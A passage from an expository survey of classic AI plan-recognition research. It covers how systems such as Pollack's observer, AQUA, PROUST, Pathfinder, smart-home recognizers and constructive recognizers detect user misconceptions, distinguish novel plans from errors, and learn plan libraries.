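Pollack also assumed, in a footnote, that the observer always takes her own beliefs to be complete and correct, so she treats the user as wrong whenever they disagree. Pollack thought this was reasonable for a system that answers questions, but added that more general conversational systems would have to drop the assumption and sometimes revise their own beliefs.

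The assumption matters most when the user has a novel plan. Suppose he knows a way to hide the mail file that works but is unknown to the expert. If she can't use her rules to explain why he expects it to work, his question is incoherent to her. If she does find an explanation, she will correct a mistake he hasn't made. Pollack dropped the assumption that the actor's beliefs match the observer's, but she still assumed that the observer's knowledge of actions is complete. Pollack's observer is still better off than Kautz's was with the bank guard, because responding "Huh?" gives the user a chance to explain himself.

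### When a true answer would mislead

Finding the flaw in a plan does not determine what else the person needs to hear. Joshi, Webber and Weischedel addressed this question in *Living Up to Expectations* in 1984, two years before Pollack's paper. They distinguished a person's stated goal from his intended goal. In their example, a student says he wants to drop a course, CIS577. His stated goal is to be out of the course, and his intended goal is to avoid failing it.

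They assumed that the expert had already worked out the intended goal, and asked which further facts she should volunteer. They held that people expect an expert to mention certain facts if they are true, and so take her silence to mean that those facts are false. If a student asks to drop a course after the deadline, "you can't" is a true answer, but he may conclude that nothing can be done. If he could still audit the course, the expert should say so. If he has no alternative, she should say that too, because otherwise he can't tell whether she considered any.

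Some of the cases Joshi and colleagues considered involve no mistake in the student's plan. He may be able to avoid failing the course by dropping it, but an incomplete would be better because it gives him more time and saves the work he has already done. His plan would be valid under Pollack's classification, which would give the expert no reason to say more. Joshi and colleagues wanted the expert to mention the better option. They also covered situations in which nothing the student does will help but an event outside his control might. The expert should then tell him about the event, and warn him if it is unlikely.

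A companion paper, Joshi, Webber and Weischedel's *Preventing False Inferences*, dealt with false beliefs that the answer itself would create. In one of its examples, a new user who has read all his messages asks how to leave the mail program. Pressing the return key will work, but only because he has no messages left to read. If the expert told him only to press return, he would probably assume that this always works, so she adds that typing "QUIT" works in all cases.

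No system can check every wrong conclusion a person might draw. Joshi and colleagues proposed that the expert consider only the knowledge she had to consult for the direct answer. This keeps the work manageable, but she will miss any false conclusion that she could detect only by using the rest of her knowledge.

As Pollack pointed out, they didn't address how an observer could infer an invalid plan in the first place. Their rules also did little to explain why the person had come to believe in it.

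### Finding the source of the mistake

Quilici, Dyer and Flowers, in *Recognizing and Responding to Plan-Oriented Misconceptions* (1988), took up that last question. Their main example is a beginner on the Unix operating system who tries to delete a file with the "rm" command but gets the message "permission denied", even though he owns the file. An advisor tells him that he needs permission to write in the directory that contains the file. He tries to give himself that permission, fails, and learns that he would have to own the directory to grant it. He concludes that one must own the directory to delete the file.

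The user is nearly right. He needs write permission on the directory to delete the file, but he needs to own the directory only if he doesn't have that permission yet. Pollack's second rule works by removing a condition, so it wouldn't find this error, where the user has added one.

Quilici and colleagues had the advisor look for two explanations. The first explains why the advisor doesn't share the user's belief. The advisor believes that write permission is a precondition for deleting the file, and that owning the directory isn't. This confirms that the user has a misconception. The second explains why the user holds the belief, and the advisor looks for it among ten stored patterns. Four deal with the wrong plan for a goal, three with wrong preconditions and three with wrong effects.

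The Unix user fits a pattern in which someone mistakes a precondition of an intermediate step for a precondition of the goal. In another pattern, the precondition the user believes in is too specific. For example, a user thinks he has to delete a file before he can create one, but he only needs free space, which he could also get by asking the system administrator. One of the patterns for effects fits a user who hits the up arrow key and believes he has deleted twenty unanswered messages, but the messages have moved to a file where the mail program doesn't look.

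The patterns don't refer to particular commands, so they can cover mistakes that nobody has listed, provided the mistakes have a familiar form. They also give the advisor specific things to look for in memory, whereas Quilici and colleagues thought SPIRIT had to reason from first principles. The researchers considered the methods compatible and suggested that an advisor could check a list of known errors first, then the patterns, and use general reasoning if both failed.

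Their program, AQUA, had handled at least two different mistaken beliefs in each class they identified. That is a wider demonstration than SPIRIT's, but AQUA had an easier task because it was given the user's beliefs as input. In the conversation about the file, the user says only that he checked and that he owns it, never that he thinks ownership is a precondition. Quilici and colleagues called it difficult to infer the belief from that remark, since the number of wrong beliefs a user could hold about preconditions is potentially infinite. AQUA did not attempt this inference, but Pollack's rules addressed part of it.

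AQUA also brought back a version of Kautz's closure axiom. To confirm that a user is mistaken about a precondition, the advisor needs to believe that the supposed precondition isn't one. It can't store every negative fact of that kind, so it assumes that any state not among an action's known preconditions isn't a precondition. Suppose a user says, correctly, that he can't delete a file while the disk is set to read-only. An advisor that has never come across a read-only disk will find a different precondition in memory, write permission on the directory, and will tell the user that he is mistaken. Quilici and colleagues suggested that the advisor might adopt a user's belief if it couldn't confirm that the belief was wrong. Under this rule, though, it can confirm that the belief is wrong whenever it knows of some other precondition.

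### An observer who may lack the knowledge

In *Models of Plans to Support Communication*, Lochbaum, Grosz and Sidner (1990) wanted to model two people planning together, such as a network manager and a colleague deciding what to do about an overloaded switch. They built on Pollack's definition because it separates the two people's beliefs, but they dropped her assumption that the observer has complete and accurate knowledge of actions, since either partner may know something the other doesn't.

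They therefore added a deliberately vague relation called "contributes". If one partner proposes an act, the other assumes she believes it contributes to the goal in some way. If, given his own beliefs, the act seems unrelated to the goal, he can object. If he has no relevant beliefs, he can ask her or take her word for it. This way, an observer no longer has to treat a plan as mistaken just because he doesn't know how an act fits into it.

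Someone who takes another person's word for a step in a plan may mistake advice for a requirement. In an example from Lochbaum and colleagues, Jack believes that to replace his car's oil filter he must first find the drain plug, perhaps because his friend Carol told him so. Carol thinks it is good practice to change the oil whenever one changes the filter. Jack can include the drain plug in his plan without knowing what it has to do with the filter, but unless he asks Carol, he can't tell that he is following her advice about maintenance and not a requirement of the job.

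## Lists of common errors and general classifications of them

Pollack's observer works out a user's mistake by reasoning from her own beliefs. A more direct remedy is to collect the mistakes people commonly make and add them to the library, marked as errors. Designers of tutoring programs did this in the 1970s and 1980s, and called the collections bug lists or bug libraries. The method suits schoolwork because thousands of students do the same exercises and many make the same mistakes.

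### Bugs in arithmetic

*Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a student who adds 328 and 917 and gets 1,345. In the right-hand column he adds 8 and 7, writes 5 and carries 1. In the middle column he adds 2, 1 and the carried 1, and correctly writes 4. In the left-hand column he adds 3, 9 and the old 1, and writes 13, because he never clears the carry after using it. Brown and colleagues didn't find this absurd, since a child who keeps track of the carry on his fingers could forget to bend them back.

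A program can represent some student mistakes as small changes to a correct procedure. For addition, it can break the procedure into smaller ones, replace one of them with a faulty version, and run the result on new problems to predict the student's wrong answers.

Whenever a column added up to 10 or more, another student wrote down the digit he should have carried and dropped the other one. His teacher thought for much of the school year that his errors were random. When a word problem required him to add 2,975 and 1,828, he answered 3,191. The teacher saw only the answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems too.

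Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, report that the diagnostic program BUGGY and its successor DEBUGGY had analyzed the work of thousands of students and produced an extensive catalogue of subtraction bugs. Brown and VanLehn accepted a bug as real only if it generated all of a student's answers on a test, including the digits of the wrong ones, a standard that a run of careless slips would be very unlikely to meet. They also found that the catalogue was converging, with only a few new bugs still turning up.

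A catalogue can stop growing and still fail to account for many students. *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and Burton, 1992) reports that programs for diagnosing subtraction errors could not diagnose about half of the children they analyzed. One likely reason is that students shift back and forth among bugs, as VanLehn says in a 1990 passage quoted in *Repair Theory (K. VanLehn)*. He calls this bug migration. If a student switches from one bug to another halfway through a test, neither bug will reproduce all of the student's answers, even if both are in the catalogue.

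### Generating the bugs instead of listing them

In *Towards a Generative Theory of Bugs*, Brown and VanLehn called the catalogue an "extensional, ad hoc theory", because it could explain a student's errors only as combinations of bugs that somebody had already specified. They wanted a theory that would explain why students have these bugs and not others, and predict the bugs in skills nobody had studied yet.

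Their repair theory derives a bug in two stages. It first deletes part of the correct procedure, to represent something the student never learned or has forgotten. On some problems, the incomplete procedure will reach an impasse, a step the student believes he can't carry out. For example, he may have to take 1 from a 0 while borrowing. Most computer programs would stop there, but a student tends to improvise. In the second stage, the theory applies rules of thumb for getting past the impasse, and "critics" reject the repairs that a student would find unreasonable. Each repair that survives should correspond to a bug.

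This also explains bug migration. A student with one stable gap in his knowledge can reach the same impasse several times and repair it differently each time, so he seems to have several bugs.

Brown and VanLehn required the theory to generate the bugs in the catalogue without generating what they called star-bugs, procedures so absurd that expert diagnosticians agree no student would follow them. They thought the repair stage was adequate but acknowledged problems with the deletion stage. Subtraction also suits the theory unusually well, because the theory can start from one standard written procedure. There are several correct ways to keep a file private or get money from a bank, and therefore many more ways to go wrong.

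### PROUST and student programs

Even a short programming assignment has many correct solutions. Johnson and Soloway (1983) built PROUST, a program that looked for the plan behind a beginner's Pascal code. One assignment was to read numbers until 99999 appeared and then report their average. A student read the first number into a variable called New and then, inside the loop, added 1 to New where he should have read the next number. They thought he had overgeneralized from counters, where adding 1 gives the next count, and expected that adding 1 to an input would give the next input. PROUST's feedback was that he seemed to be trying to read the next value and needed a READ statement like the one he had used earlier.

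PROUST began with a description of the assignment and broke it down into goals, such as counting the days on which it rained. For each goal, it retrieved stored programming plans and looked for them in the student's code. If a plan only partly matched, PROUST tried to explain the difference. It had 15 rules for recognizing unusual ways of writing a plan and a collection of common bugs and misconceptions. It then compared possible interpretations of the program and preferred those with fewer or less severe bugs.

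In Johnson and Soloway's main example, students had to report the number of days with a valid rainfall reading, including readings of zero, and the number of rainy days. One program adds 1 to a variable called Valid on dry days and to a variable called Rainy on wet days, but later divides the total rainfall by Valid to get the average. The student may have meant to increase Valid on wet days too and left out the line. Or he may have meant to count dry and wet days separately and add the two counts, but forgot the addition and also used Valid to mean two different things. PROUST chose the first explanation because it ranked using one variable for two purposes as an extremely severe bug.

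Johnson and Soloway tested PROUST on 206 students' solutions to the rainfall problem, using each student's first version that had no syntax errors.

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Programs tested | 206 |
| Programs with a full bug report | 137 (67%) |
| Bugs in those 137 programs | 444 |
| Bugs PROUST identified correctly | 419 (94%) |
| Bugs it missed | 25 |
| Reports of bugs that didn't exist | 32 |

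About one in fourteen of the bugs that PROUST reported was therefore a false alarm. The 94% also leaves out the 69 programs that PROUST could not interpret well enough to analyze, which probably contained a larger share of unfamiliar mistakes. PROUST gave no advice on them, because Johnson and Soloway thought that no advice was better than bad advice. This was an improvement on Kautz's observer, which would have concluded that the bank guard was a robber. PROUST also had information that few observers have, because the assignment specified the student's goal.

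Johnson and Soloway saw no fundamental obstacle to raising PROUST's overall success rate to 80%. But they expected it always to have trouble with bugs too rare to be worth adding, novel plans it could not predict, and ambiguities only a conversation with the student could resolve. They suggested sending students to a human teacher in these cases.

They also had evidence that a list of bugs was not enough by itself. An earlier system, MENO, had compared students' programs with a database of bug templates without considering how the parts of a program fitted together, and in their words it "failed miserably". The line that adds 1 to New illustrates the problem, because it is correct in a program that counts but a bug in one that should be reading input.

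### Ways a plan can go wrong

Randall Calistri wanted to do without lists of particular mistakes. He argued that many studies had shown such lists to be too limited to cover the full range of mistakes people make, citing Carroll and Aaronson's *Learning by Doing with Simulated Help* (1988) as an example. He instead started from the parts of a plan and asked how each could be wrong. The resulting categories aren't specific to subtraction, Pascal or any other subject, so a designer can apply them to any library of correct plans.

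In his doctoral thesis, *Classifying and Detecting Plan-Based Misconceptions for Robust Plans*, Calistri (1990) found sixteen ways to construct a plan improperly. An observer who sees only what a person does or asks can't tell all of them apart, so Calistri reduced them to ten that can be both detected and distinguished.

Calistri described the classification as complete for plans that fit his way of representing them. This qualification matters because his number of categories had changed. Fifteen months before the thesis, *Classifying and Detecting Plan-Based Misconceptions* (Calistri, 1989) had listed fifteen categories and reduced them to five. A list of every way a plan can fail depends on what the designer thinks a plan consists of, so it has no category for a mistake about something the representation leaves out.

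The ten categories fall into two groups. One group, constraint misconceptions, covers errors about bindings (which particular person, place or thing fills a role in the plan), preconditions and the order of steps. Suppose a library's plan for hunting is to buy a permit at the town hall, get a gun and go to the woods. A man who drives to woods where hunting is banned has a wrong binding. If he sets off without a permit, he has neglected a precondition, and if he goes to the woods and then home for his gun, he has the order wrong. In each case, the observer can still find the man's plan in the library and only has to explain why he violates one of its constraints.

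Structural misconceptions concern how steps make up a plan. If a man goes to a bank because he thinks banks sell hunting permits, his plan isn't in the library, since no correct plan for hunting includes going to a bank. To find his plan, the observer has to alter the library's plans until one fits.

Structural misconceptions require far more search than constraint misconceptions. Calistri showed that allowing for constraint misconceptions does not increase the asymptotic complexity of the search, meaning that the work grows with the size of the problem no faster than it does for correct plans. Allowing for structural misconceptions causes what he called a very severe combinatorial explosion. As a rough illustration, if a plan has five steps and the library contains 100 kinds of step, there are 495 ways to replace one step with a wrong one and 98,010 ways to replace two. These figures are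 for a single plan and don't include added or omitted steps.

### Searching for the most probable mistake

Calistri's program, Pathfinder, dealt with the explosion by considering the most probable explanations first. It used a version of A*, a standard search method that keeps a list of partial solutions and always extends the most promising one. In Pathfinder, a partial solution was an incomplete explanation of the user's question, and its promise was its probability so far. Under certain assumptions, that probability is a product:

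P(explanation) = P(step 1) × P(step 2) × … × P(mistake 1) × P(mistake 2) × …

Suppose a man asks a bank teller for a hunting permit. He may have mistaken the bank for the town hall next door, or he may believe that banks sell permits. Both explanations assume that he wants a permit, which we can give a probability of 0.1. If the probability of confusing the buildings is 0.02 and the probability of believing that banks sell permits is 0.001, the two explanations have probabilities of 0.002 and 0.0001, so the first is twenty times as probable. The search can ignore any unfinished explanation whose probability has fallen below 0.002, since multiplying by further probabilities can't raise it.

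Numbers like 0.02 are hard to find. Calistri considered the probabilities of steps fairly easy to estimate, but nobody has statistics on how often people confuse a particular bank with a particular town hall. He therefore broke the probability of a mistake down into features that Pathfinder could calculate from a model of what the user knew when it came across a possible mistake. One feature was similarity. People are more likely to confuse things that are alike, so the 0.02 should be higher if the buildings look the same and lower if they don't. Each category of mistake had its own set of features.

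Pathfinder went well beyond Kautz's catch-all Error event because it could propose a specific mistake that nobody had listed and estimate how believable it was. A designer still had to decide which features mattered and how much, and the method treated the features as independent.

### What the tests of Pathfinder measured

To test the theory, Calistri collected over 100 real exchanges from sources including a Usenet newsgroup, a radio talk show and online computer dialogues. People asked about income taxes, investments, the Unix operating system and the text editor Emacs, among other things. As far as he knew, the collection was ten times the size of any other.

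He classified all but 3 of 97 examples. Some fitted more than one category. Pollack's example of a call to the hospital that Kathy has left could count either as calling the wrong place or as neglecting the requirement that Kathy be there. In such cases, Pathfinder used the category that was easier to search.

Calistri then ran Pathfinder on 58 examples, of which 39 came directly from the transcripts and 19 were variations on them. In 53 cases (91%), its interpretations were completely reasonable and believable. In 4 others, it ranked the correct explanation first but assigned unreasonable probabilities to the alternatives, and in 1 it chose the wrong explanation. These results are much better than those of the subtraction programs and cover a far wider range of subjects. But the 58 cases were not all independent, and Calistri collected the transcripts between the two versions of his classification,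 so the transcripts may have influenced the categories he tested on them.

A larger limitation is that the tests covered only people who had made a mistake. *An Annotated Compendium of Naturally Occurring Plan-Based Misconceptions* (Calistri, 1989), the published collection, consists of dialogues that contain misconceptions. Tests on such examples can measure how well a program explains mistakes, but not how often it finds mistakes in correct plans. For a help system, that rate could matter more. If one question in twenty rests on a mistake, a program that misreads one correct plan in twenty will make about as many false corrections as true ones, even if it catches every real mistake.

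Novel plans are especially likely to cause false corrections, because Pathfinder looked for structural misconceptions whenever a person's plan was not in its library. Such a program will classify the man who hunts with a bow as having used the wrong weapon. The similarity feature could make this worse. His plan works because a bow, like a gun, kills at a distance, but that similarity would also raise the estimated probability that he has confused the two.

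### Errors in familiar activities

People with Alzheimer's disease, unlike students and new computer users who are still learning, make mistakes in activities they have known for most of their lives. A smart home meant to help them has to recognize both the activity and the error. In *A Smart Home Agent for Plan Recognition*, Bouchard, Giroux and Bouzouane proposed that the observer compose erroneous plans, which they called "implicit extra-plans", from the known ones while it watches. Suppose the library contains making tea and making pasta, which both start with boiling water. The observer can combine them into a plan in which someone boils water for pasta and puts a tea bag in the pot. Nobody has to list that error in advance, and anticipating it gives the system a chance to step in.

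Bouchard and colleagues had installed the system in their smart-home laboratory but were still planning experiments based on real cases. Their paper therefore shows that the method can be implemented but gives no error rates. The method is also limited because it composes plans only from activities already in the library.

Three of the same researchers worked on a later system, described in *Possibilistic Behavior Recognition in Smart Homes for Cognitive Assistance* (Roy, Giroux and colleagues). It stores each activity with its steps and the normal delays between them. Watching television, for example, consists of sitting on the couch, turning the set on and later turning it off. The system distinguishes four kinds of error: leaving the wrong amount of time between steps, doing them in the wrong order, adding irrelevant actions, and failing to finish. It also allows for a person who is carrying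 out two activities at once without any error. A woman who fills the kettle while the television is on may have lost track of what she was doing, or she may be making tea while she watches.

Most recognizers assume that the actor is behaving coherently unless the evidence suggests otherwise. Roy and colleagues thought that this was unreasonable for their patients, and they wanted normal and erroneous explanations to start out equally possible. They used possibility theory, in which each explanation has a value for how possible it is, and the values don't have to add up to one. A second measure, necessity, is how far the best explanation of one kind exceeds the best explanation of any other kind:

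N(error) = highest possibility of any explanation − highest possibility of any normal explanation.

If the best normal explanation and the best erroneous one both have a possibility of 1, the necessity of an error and the necessity of normal behavior are both 0. The observer can therefore represent having no idea which explanation is right, whereas a Bayesian observer has to divide the probability between them. But the explanations still come from a library of stored activities, so if a resident takes up a hobby that isn't in it, the system can explain her actions only as irrelevant additions to some other activity.

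*Hierarchical Task Recognition and Planning in Smart Homes with Partial Observability*, a thesis on helping older adults with cognitive impairments, tests a recognition algorithm on simulated people. The algorithm was nearly 100% accurate when a person had one goal and took only correct steps. Wrong steps combined with several goals made recognition harder, and the thesis describes performance on the hardest cases as acceptable when the sensors were more than 95% reliable. The wrong steps were limited to the kinds that the simulation could produce.

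## Building an unlisted plan while the recognizer runs

Pathfinder would have treated the man who hunts with a bow as mistaken. To recognize that his plan works, an observer has to construct the plan during recognition, either by reasoning about what his actions accomplish or by getting the missing information from him.

### Chaining actions together

James Allen's late-1970s program for answering travelers' questions reasoned about what actions accomplish. It could build a chain from a question to a goal by repeatedly applying rules that linked preconditions to actions. Woods (1990) explains in *Plan Recognition* that the program inferred the links between small actions and larger plans rather than looking them up.

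The same method would work for the bow. Taking a bow out of the cupboard gives the man a weapon. Shooting a deer requires a weapon and a deer within range, and going to the woods brings him within range of deer. A program with descriptions of these three actions can connect the bow to hunting even if every stored plan for hunting uses a gun.

But the bow also connects to many other things. Suppose each action makes five others possible, and the program follows every chain that starts from the bow.

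| Further actions in the chain | Chains of exactly that length | All chains up to that length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 25 | 30 |
| 4 | 625 | 780 |
| 8 | 390,625 | 488,280 |

The table could go on forever, because a man can always go home and set out again. This is why Kautz used only stored plans. A second observation adds to the problem, because if each of two actions starts 780 chains, there are 608,400 pairs of chains that might belong together. Allen's program avoided this by handling only one observation at a time.

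It also worked from both ends. It started from a goal that a traveler might have and simulated his planning to see what he would need to ask. Woods points out that it had to consider only two main goals, boarding a train and meeting one. Suppose a program is looking for chains of four actions, with five possible actions at each step in either direction. If it searches two steps forward from the observation and two steps back from each of the two goals, it builds 90 partial chains, compared with 780 if it searches all four steps from one end.

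The program rated the surviving explanations. For example, it gave a low rating to one that implied a goal the traveler had already achieved. If two incompatible explanations had about the same rating, it asked him which was right. It then tried to carry out his plan itself, looking for obstacles it could help with, such as his not knowing the gate. Woods credits the program with understanding sentence fragments, which make sense only to a listener who knows the plan behind them.

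Allen's program therefore did not need a complete list of methods, but it relied on its designer to supply a short list of goals and descriptions of actions. If a man asked when the Montreal train leaves because he wanted to photograph it pulling out, the program would conclude that he wanted to board it.

### Constructive plan recognition

In *Plan Recognition for Space Telerobotics*, Goodman and Litman wanted to recognize longer sequences of actions without a complete library. In space telerobotics, astronauts operate robots by remote control and have to improvise when something unexpected happens, so nobody can store all their plans in advance. The program Goodman and Litman had built, however, was for chemical engineers.

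In that program, CHECS, an engineer designs a process by placing icons for equipment and connecting them with pipes. After each step, a modified version of Kautz's recognizer infers which stored process the engineer is working towards. If the engineer adds a tank of raw material and then a still, which separates chemicals, CHECS suggests a heat exchanger, because the input to a still has to be hot. It can also recognize that a reactor followed by a separate heater does the same job as a reactor with a heating coil inside, so the library covers some variations that nobody listed individually.

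But most designs are new, and CHECS treated any design that didn't achieve a stored plan as invalid. At its strictest, it allowed only actions that could lead to one of the designs it had inferred, so its assumption about what engineers do limited their choices. Goodman and Litman concluded that standard recognizers gave an interface too much control over its user.

They proposed an alternative called constructive plan recognition. It starts by trying to match the user's actions to the library. If that fails, it checks whether the actions are "purposeful", meaning that they could be steps towards some goal, even an unknown one. Suppose the engineer adds A and then B, and no stored process combines them. The pair can pass in any of three ways:

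- A brings about what B requires. A heat exchanger followed by a still would pass, because the exchanger heats the still's input.
- The program can fill the gap between A and B with other actions. A tank followed by a still would pass, because a heat exchanger could go between them.
- The pair partly matches a sequence that the program already knows to be purposeful.

If A neither supplies what B requires nor interferes with it, the program draws no firm conclusion. It records what is missing and predicts that some other action will supply it before the design is finished.

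Goodman and Litman expected these checks to keep the search under control, because the program would use chaining to test actions it had already observed, not to propose whole plans. Checking whether one action supplies what another requires takes a single comparison. But filling a gap between actions still requires some search. With five possible actions at each step, there are 155 ways to fill a gap with one to three actions.

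They were also investigating whether a program could adapt a stored plan to fit the new actions, for example by replacing the gun with a bow in the plan for hunting. Pathfinder could make the same replacement, but it would record the bow as an error. Which program is right depends on whether a bow can serve the gun's purpose in the plan.

*Plan Recognition For Intelligent Interfaces* had suggested that a mismatch with the library could guide the recognition of a novel plan or help to resolve a miscommunication. Goodman and Litman's program first assumes that the user's plan has a purpose and looks for it. If it finds none, it treats the plan as an error and tries to repair it.

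CHECS showed what a standard recognizer could and couldn't do for a designer, but constructive recognition was still a proposal, so there are no figures for how often it would misclassify a novel plan as an error. Chemical design is also a favorable case, because every process consists of operations from a small, well-defined set. The recognizer's developer can describe what each operation does, which would be much harder for everything a person might do with a bow.

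A group at the University of Massachusetts did build a program that tried to explain unexpected actions. *Reasoning About Exceptions During Plan Execution Monitoring* (Broverman and Croft, 1987) deals with offices where a planning program helps people carry out tasks, and they sometimes do something that isn't in the plan. *Building an Intelligent Assistant* (Lesser and Croft, 1990) describes the resulting system, in which a component called SPANDEX classifies the unexpected action and constructs an explanation of how it may fit into the current plan. SPANDEX had an easier problem than CHECS because the planner was already helping with the task, so the goal was given. If a clerk orders a printer by telephone when the plan calls for a form, the program only has to work out whether a telephone call can also get a printer.

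### Getting the plan from the user

A user with a novel plan usually knows what it is. Robin Cohen and others at the University of Waterloo therefore worked on recognizers that would accept new information from the user, including steps missing from the library and when the user meant to carry them out.

Her colleague Bruce Spencer divided the problem into two tasks in *Assimilation in Plan Recognition via Truth Maintenance with Reduced Redundancy*. The recognizer has to obtain new planning information when it needs it, then work that information into its candidates, the explanations it is still considering. Spencer concentrated on the second task.

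A recognizer that adds a plan while it runs also has to withdraw any conclusions that relied on the old list being complete. Suppose Kautz's observer has deduced that the bank guard is a robber, and someone then explains what guards do. The observer has to start considering guard duty, and withdraw the deduction and every other conclusion that depended on it.

The simplest solution is to add the new plan and start again from the first observation. Spencer rejected this because most uses of plan recognition require a prompt response. If the new plan could account for only two of twenty observations, much of the earlier work would still be valid and repeating it would be wasteful. Spencer wanted instead to repair the candidates and keep whatever the new information had not affected.

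To do this, a program has to record which assumptions each conclusion depends on. Such programs are called truth maintenance systems. The best-known one, by Johan de Kleer, labels each conclusion with the sets of assumptions that support it. Spencer found it unsuitable because plan recognition involves many either-or statements ("he is hunting or robbing a bank"), which de Kleer's system handled with extra searches and repeated work. He reduced the repeated work in linear resolution, a proof method in which each step builds on the result of the one before. He then used the refined method to build a new truth maintenance system, and built a plan recognizer on top of that.

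Cohen, Spencer and Hoyt (1994), in *Designing a tool to allow updates during plan recognition*, describe a later system with a graphical tool that let users add to the library or correct it while the recognizer was running. The system then amended its list of candidates without starting again. This shows that a working program can support the repair, but a person still has to do the hardest part, which is noticing that the library is wrong and knowing how to fix it.

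### When the right question hides the problem

A program could take on some of that work by asking questions. Cohen, Schmidt and van Beek, in *A Framework for Soliciting Clarification from Users During Plan Recognition*, designed one that advises university students and tries to ask as few questions as possible. In one example, a student asks whether to enroll in CMPUT 165. The library contains 40 plans he might have. For two of them, both in computing science, the course is a good choice. For the other 38, the program would warn him about the same computing science requirements.

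The program only needs to ask whether he intends to enter the department of computing science. If he says no, 38 plans remain, and the same warning applies to all of them. The program therefore doesn't need to identify his exact plan by asking about his degree, then his area of science, then his department.

This works well for a student whose plan is among the 40. But suppose he already has a degree and wants the course for his job. He truthfully says no, and the program gives him the warning meant for the other 38 plans. Nothing in the exchange shows that his plan isn't on the list. The longer series of questions would have begun by asking whether he wanted a degree in engineering, science or arts, which would at least have revealed the misunderstanding to him. So the most efficient question for choosing among listed plans can be a poor one for discovering an unlisted plan.

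Cohen and colleagues built on Kautz's approach and left for future work how a program should question people who have novel plans. They had tried their methods on examples from course advising and cooking, but not yet on students. They also discuss a proposal by Wu, who wanted programs to ask about novel plans. Wu had considered when a program should ask a question, but not how to choose a good one.

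### Telling a novel plan from a mistake

When a plan doesn't match the library, the observer learns only that the two differ. If it knows the actor's goal and has accurate descriptions of his actions, it can show that the plan works by building a chain from the actions to the goal. It can show that the plan fails by finding an unmet requirement, such as that Kathy be in the hospital when Pollack phones. Often it can do neither. Goodman and Litman's method would eventually treat these unresolved cases as errors, although the observer may not know enough to decide.

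For example, if the observer's descriptions don't mention that a bow is a weapon, the observer will expect the man to pick up a gun at some point. When he shoots at a deer without one, it will decide that he has made a mistake. Constructive recognition can work without a library that lists every plan, but it can identify mistakes reliably only if the descriptions list every effect that matters.

It is also not enough for the actions to fit together. When Pollack's user restricts his mail file to faculty, opening the settings lets him make the change, and the change takes effect, so his actions look purposeful. An observer who doesn't know about Tom cannot find the mistake.

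Missing facts about the situation cause similar trouble. Lesser and Croft give the example of a programmer testing a new version of some software. Which tests she should run depends on her testing strategy, which the assistant can't observe. If the assistant accepts any test, it will miss her mistakes, but if it accepts only the tests it expects, it will reject some sensible ones. Their program GRAPPLE makes plausible assumptions about what it can't observe and treats actions that fit them as more credible. If an action doesn't fit, GRAPPLE can revise its assumptions instead of rejecting the action.

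Asking the actor why he acted resolves many of these cases, because his answer often reveals either a method the observer didn't know about or a false belief. But the observer still has to check the answer. If Pollack's user explained that faculty-only permission keeps Tom out, and a program added this to its library, the program would give other people the same bad advice.

In keyhole recognition, the observer can't ask questions, and it may have to wait to see whether the plan works. If the man comes home with a deer, that is good evidence that people can hunt with bows. This evidence comes too late to help the observer predict what he would do, but the observer can store the plan and use it to recognize what the next hunter is doing.

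The bank guard's actions match the plan for robbery, so a recognizer that builds new plans only after a failed match would never build one for the guard.

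## Learning plan libraries from recorded behavior

A bank that has recorded its visitors for a year has plenty of evidence about guards. If someone labels each recording with what the visitor was doing, a program can learn that a person who brings a gun at opening time and stands by the door all day is probably guarding the bank. Nobody has to write the plan down, and the program doesn't have to wait until a match fails to learn it.

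Writing a plan library by hand is usually laborious and requires extensive domain knowledge (Pereira, 2020, *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models*). Researchers have been trying to learn plans from examples since the 1980s, using methods that take quite different inputs.

| Method | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining one example | One successful story, plus knowledge of what actions accomplish | A general plan |
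| Abstracting from many examples | Many recorded sequences of actions | Plans broken down into steps |
| Storing cases | Past plans and the situations they passed through | A growing collection of specific plans |
| Learning a grammar | Successful sequences, each labeled with its goal | Rules for combining actions, with probabilities |
| Adapting a recognizer | A working recognizer and one person's recent actions, unlabeled | Settings that suit that person |

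### Learning a plan from one story

*Learning Schemata for Natural Language Processing* (Mooney and DeJong, 1985) describes a program that reads stories and tries to explain the characters' actions in terms of their goals. When a character reaches an interesting goal in a novel way, the program drops the details that the explanation doesn't depend on and stores the rest as a new plan.

Suppose a story says that Tom took his grandfather's bow to Miller's Wood on a Tuesday and shot a deer. The explanation requires only that Tom had a weapon and a deer was within range. The program can therefore leave out the day, the grandfather and the particular wood, and store a plan in which anyone with a weapon goes wherever there are deer to shoot one. Mooney's thesis, *A General Explanation-Based Learning Mechanism and Its Application to Narrative Understanding*, reports that the program, GENESIS, could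 then process stories it couldn't process before.

GENESIS can learn a plan from one example because it already has so much background knowledge. Without the fact that a bow is a weapon, it couldn't explain what happened to the deer and would have no plan to store. Constructive recognition had the same weakness, but GENESIS has the advantage of working from the outcome of the hunt. *Learning plans for an intelligent assistant by observing user behavior* (1990) describes a project to use the same kind of learning in a large expert system for helping pilots, so that the system could learn new plans by observing its users.

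### Learning from many recordings

Someone adding a help system to existing software may have no good description of what the software's commands do, but can easily record people using them. Bauer (1998), in *Acquisition of Abstract Plan Descriptions for Plan Recognition*, showed how to extract plan steps from such recordings. *From Interaction Data to Plan Libraries* added an algorithm that groups similar sequences and builds the library from these groups, and its tests indicated that the resulting libraries worked for plan recognition.

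These methods rely on repetition, whereas GENESIS relied on explanation. If a hundred recorded hunters all fetched a weapon and went to the woods, but stopped at different shops on the way, the weapon and the woods look like steps in the plan and the shops don't. But a habit can also look like a step. If nearly all of the hunters stopped for coffee, a program with no information about what coffee does could include it as a step in hunting.

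A program can also keep its recordings more or less as they are and compare each new actor with the most similar past one, which is called case-based recognition. Blaylock and Allen's *Recognizing Instantiated Goals using Statistical Methods* discusses a case-based recognizer by Cox and Kerkez, designed to handle novel input. The recognizer can start with few or no plans and adds plans as it observes them, so the library doesn't fill up with plans that nobody follows.

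Its main idea is to store the situation after each action as well as the action itself. A man with a bow has done something no stored hunter did, but once he is armed and among the trees, his situation resembles theirs, so the recognizer can predict that he will look for deer. The recognizer must have access to the state of the world, which is easy to provide when the actor is a planning program in a simulation, as in this research. Early on, many situations match nothing in the library. Falling back on the nearest stored situation helped, though how much depended on the domain. The recognizer would still have trouble telling the bank guard from a robber, since both are armed and inside a bank.

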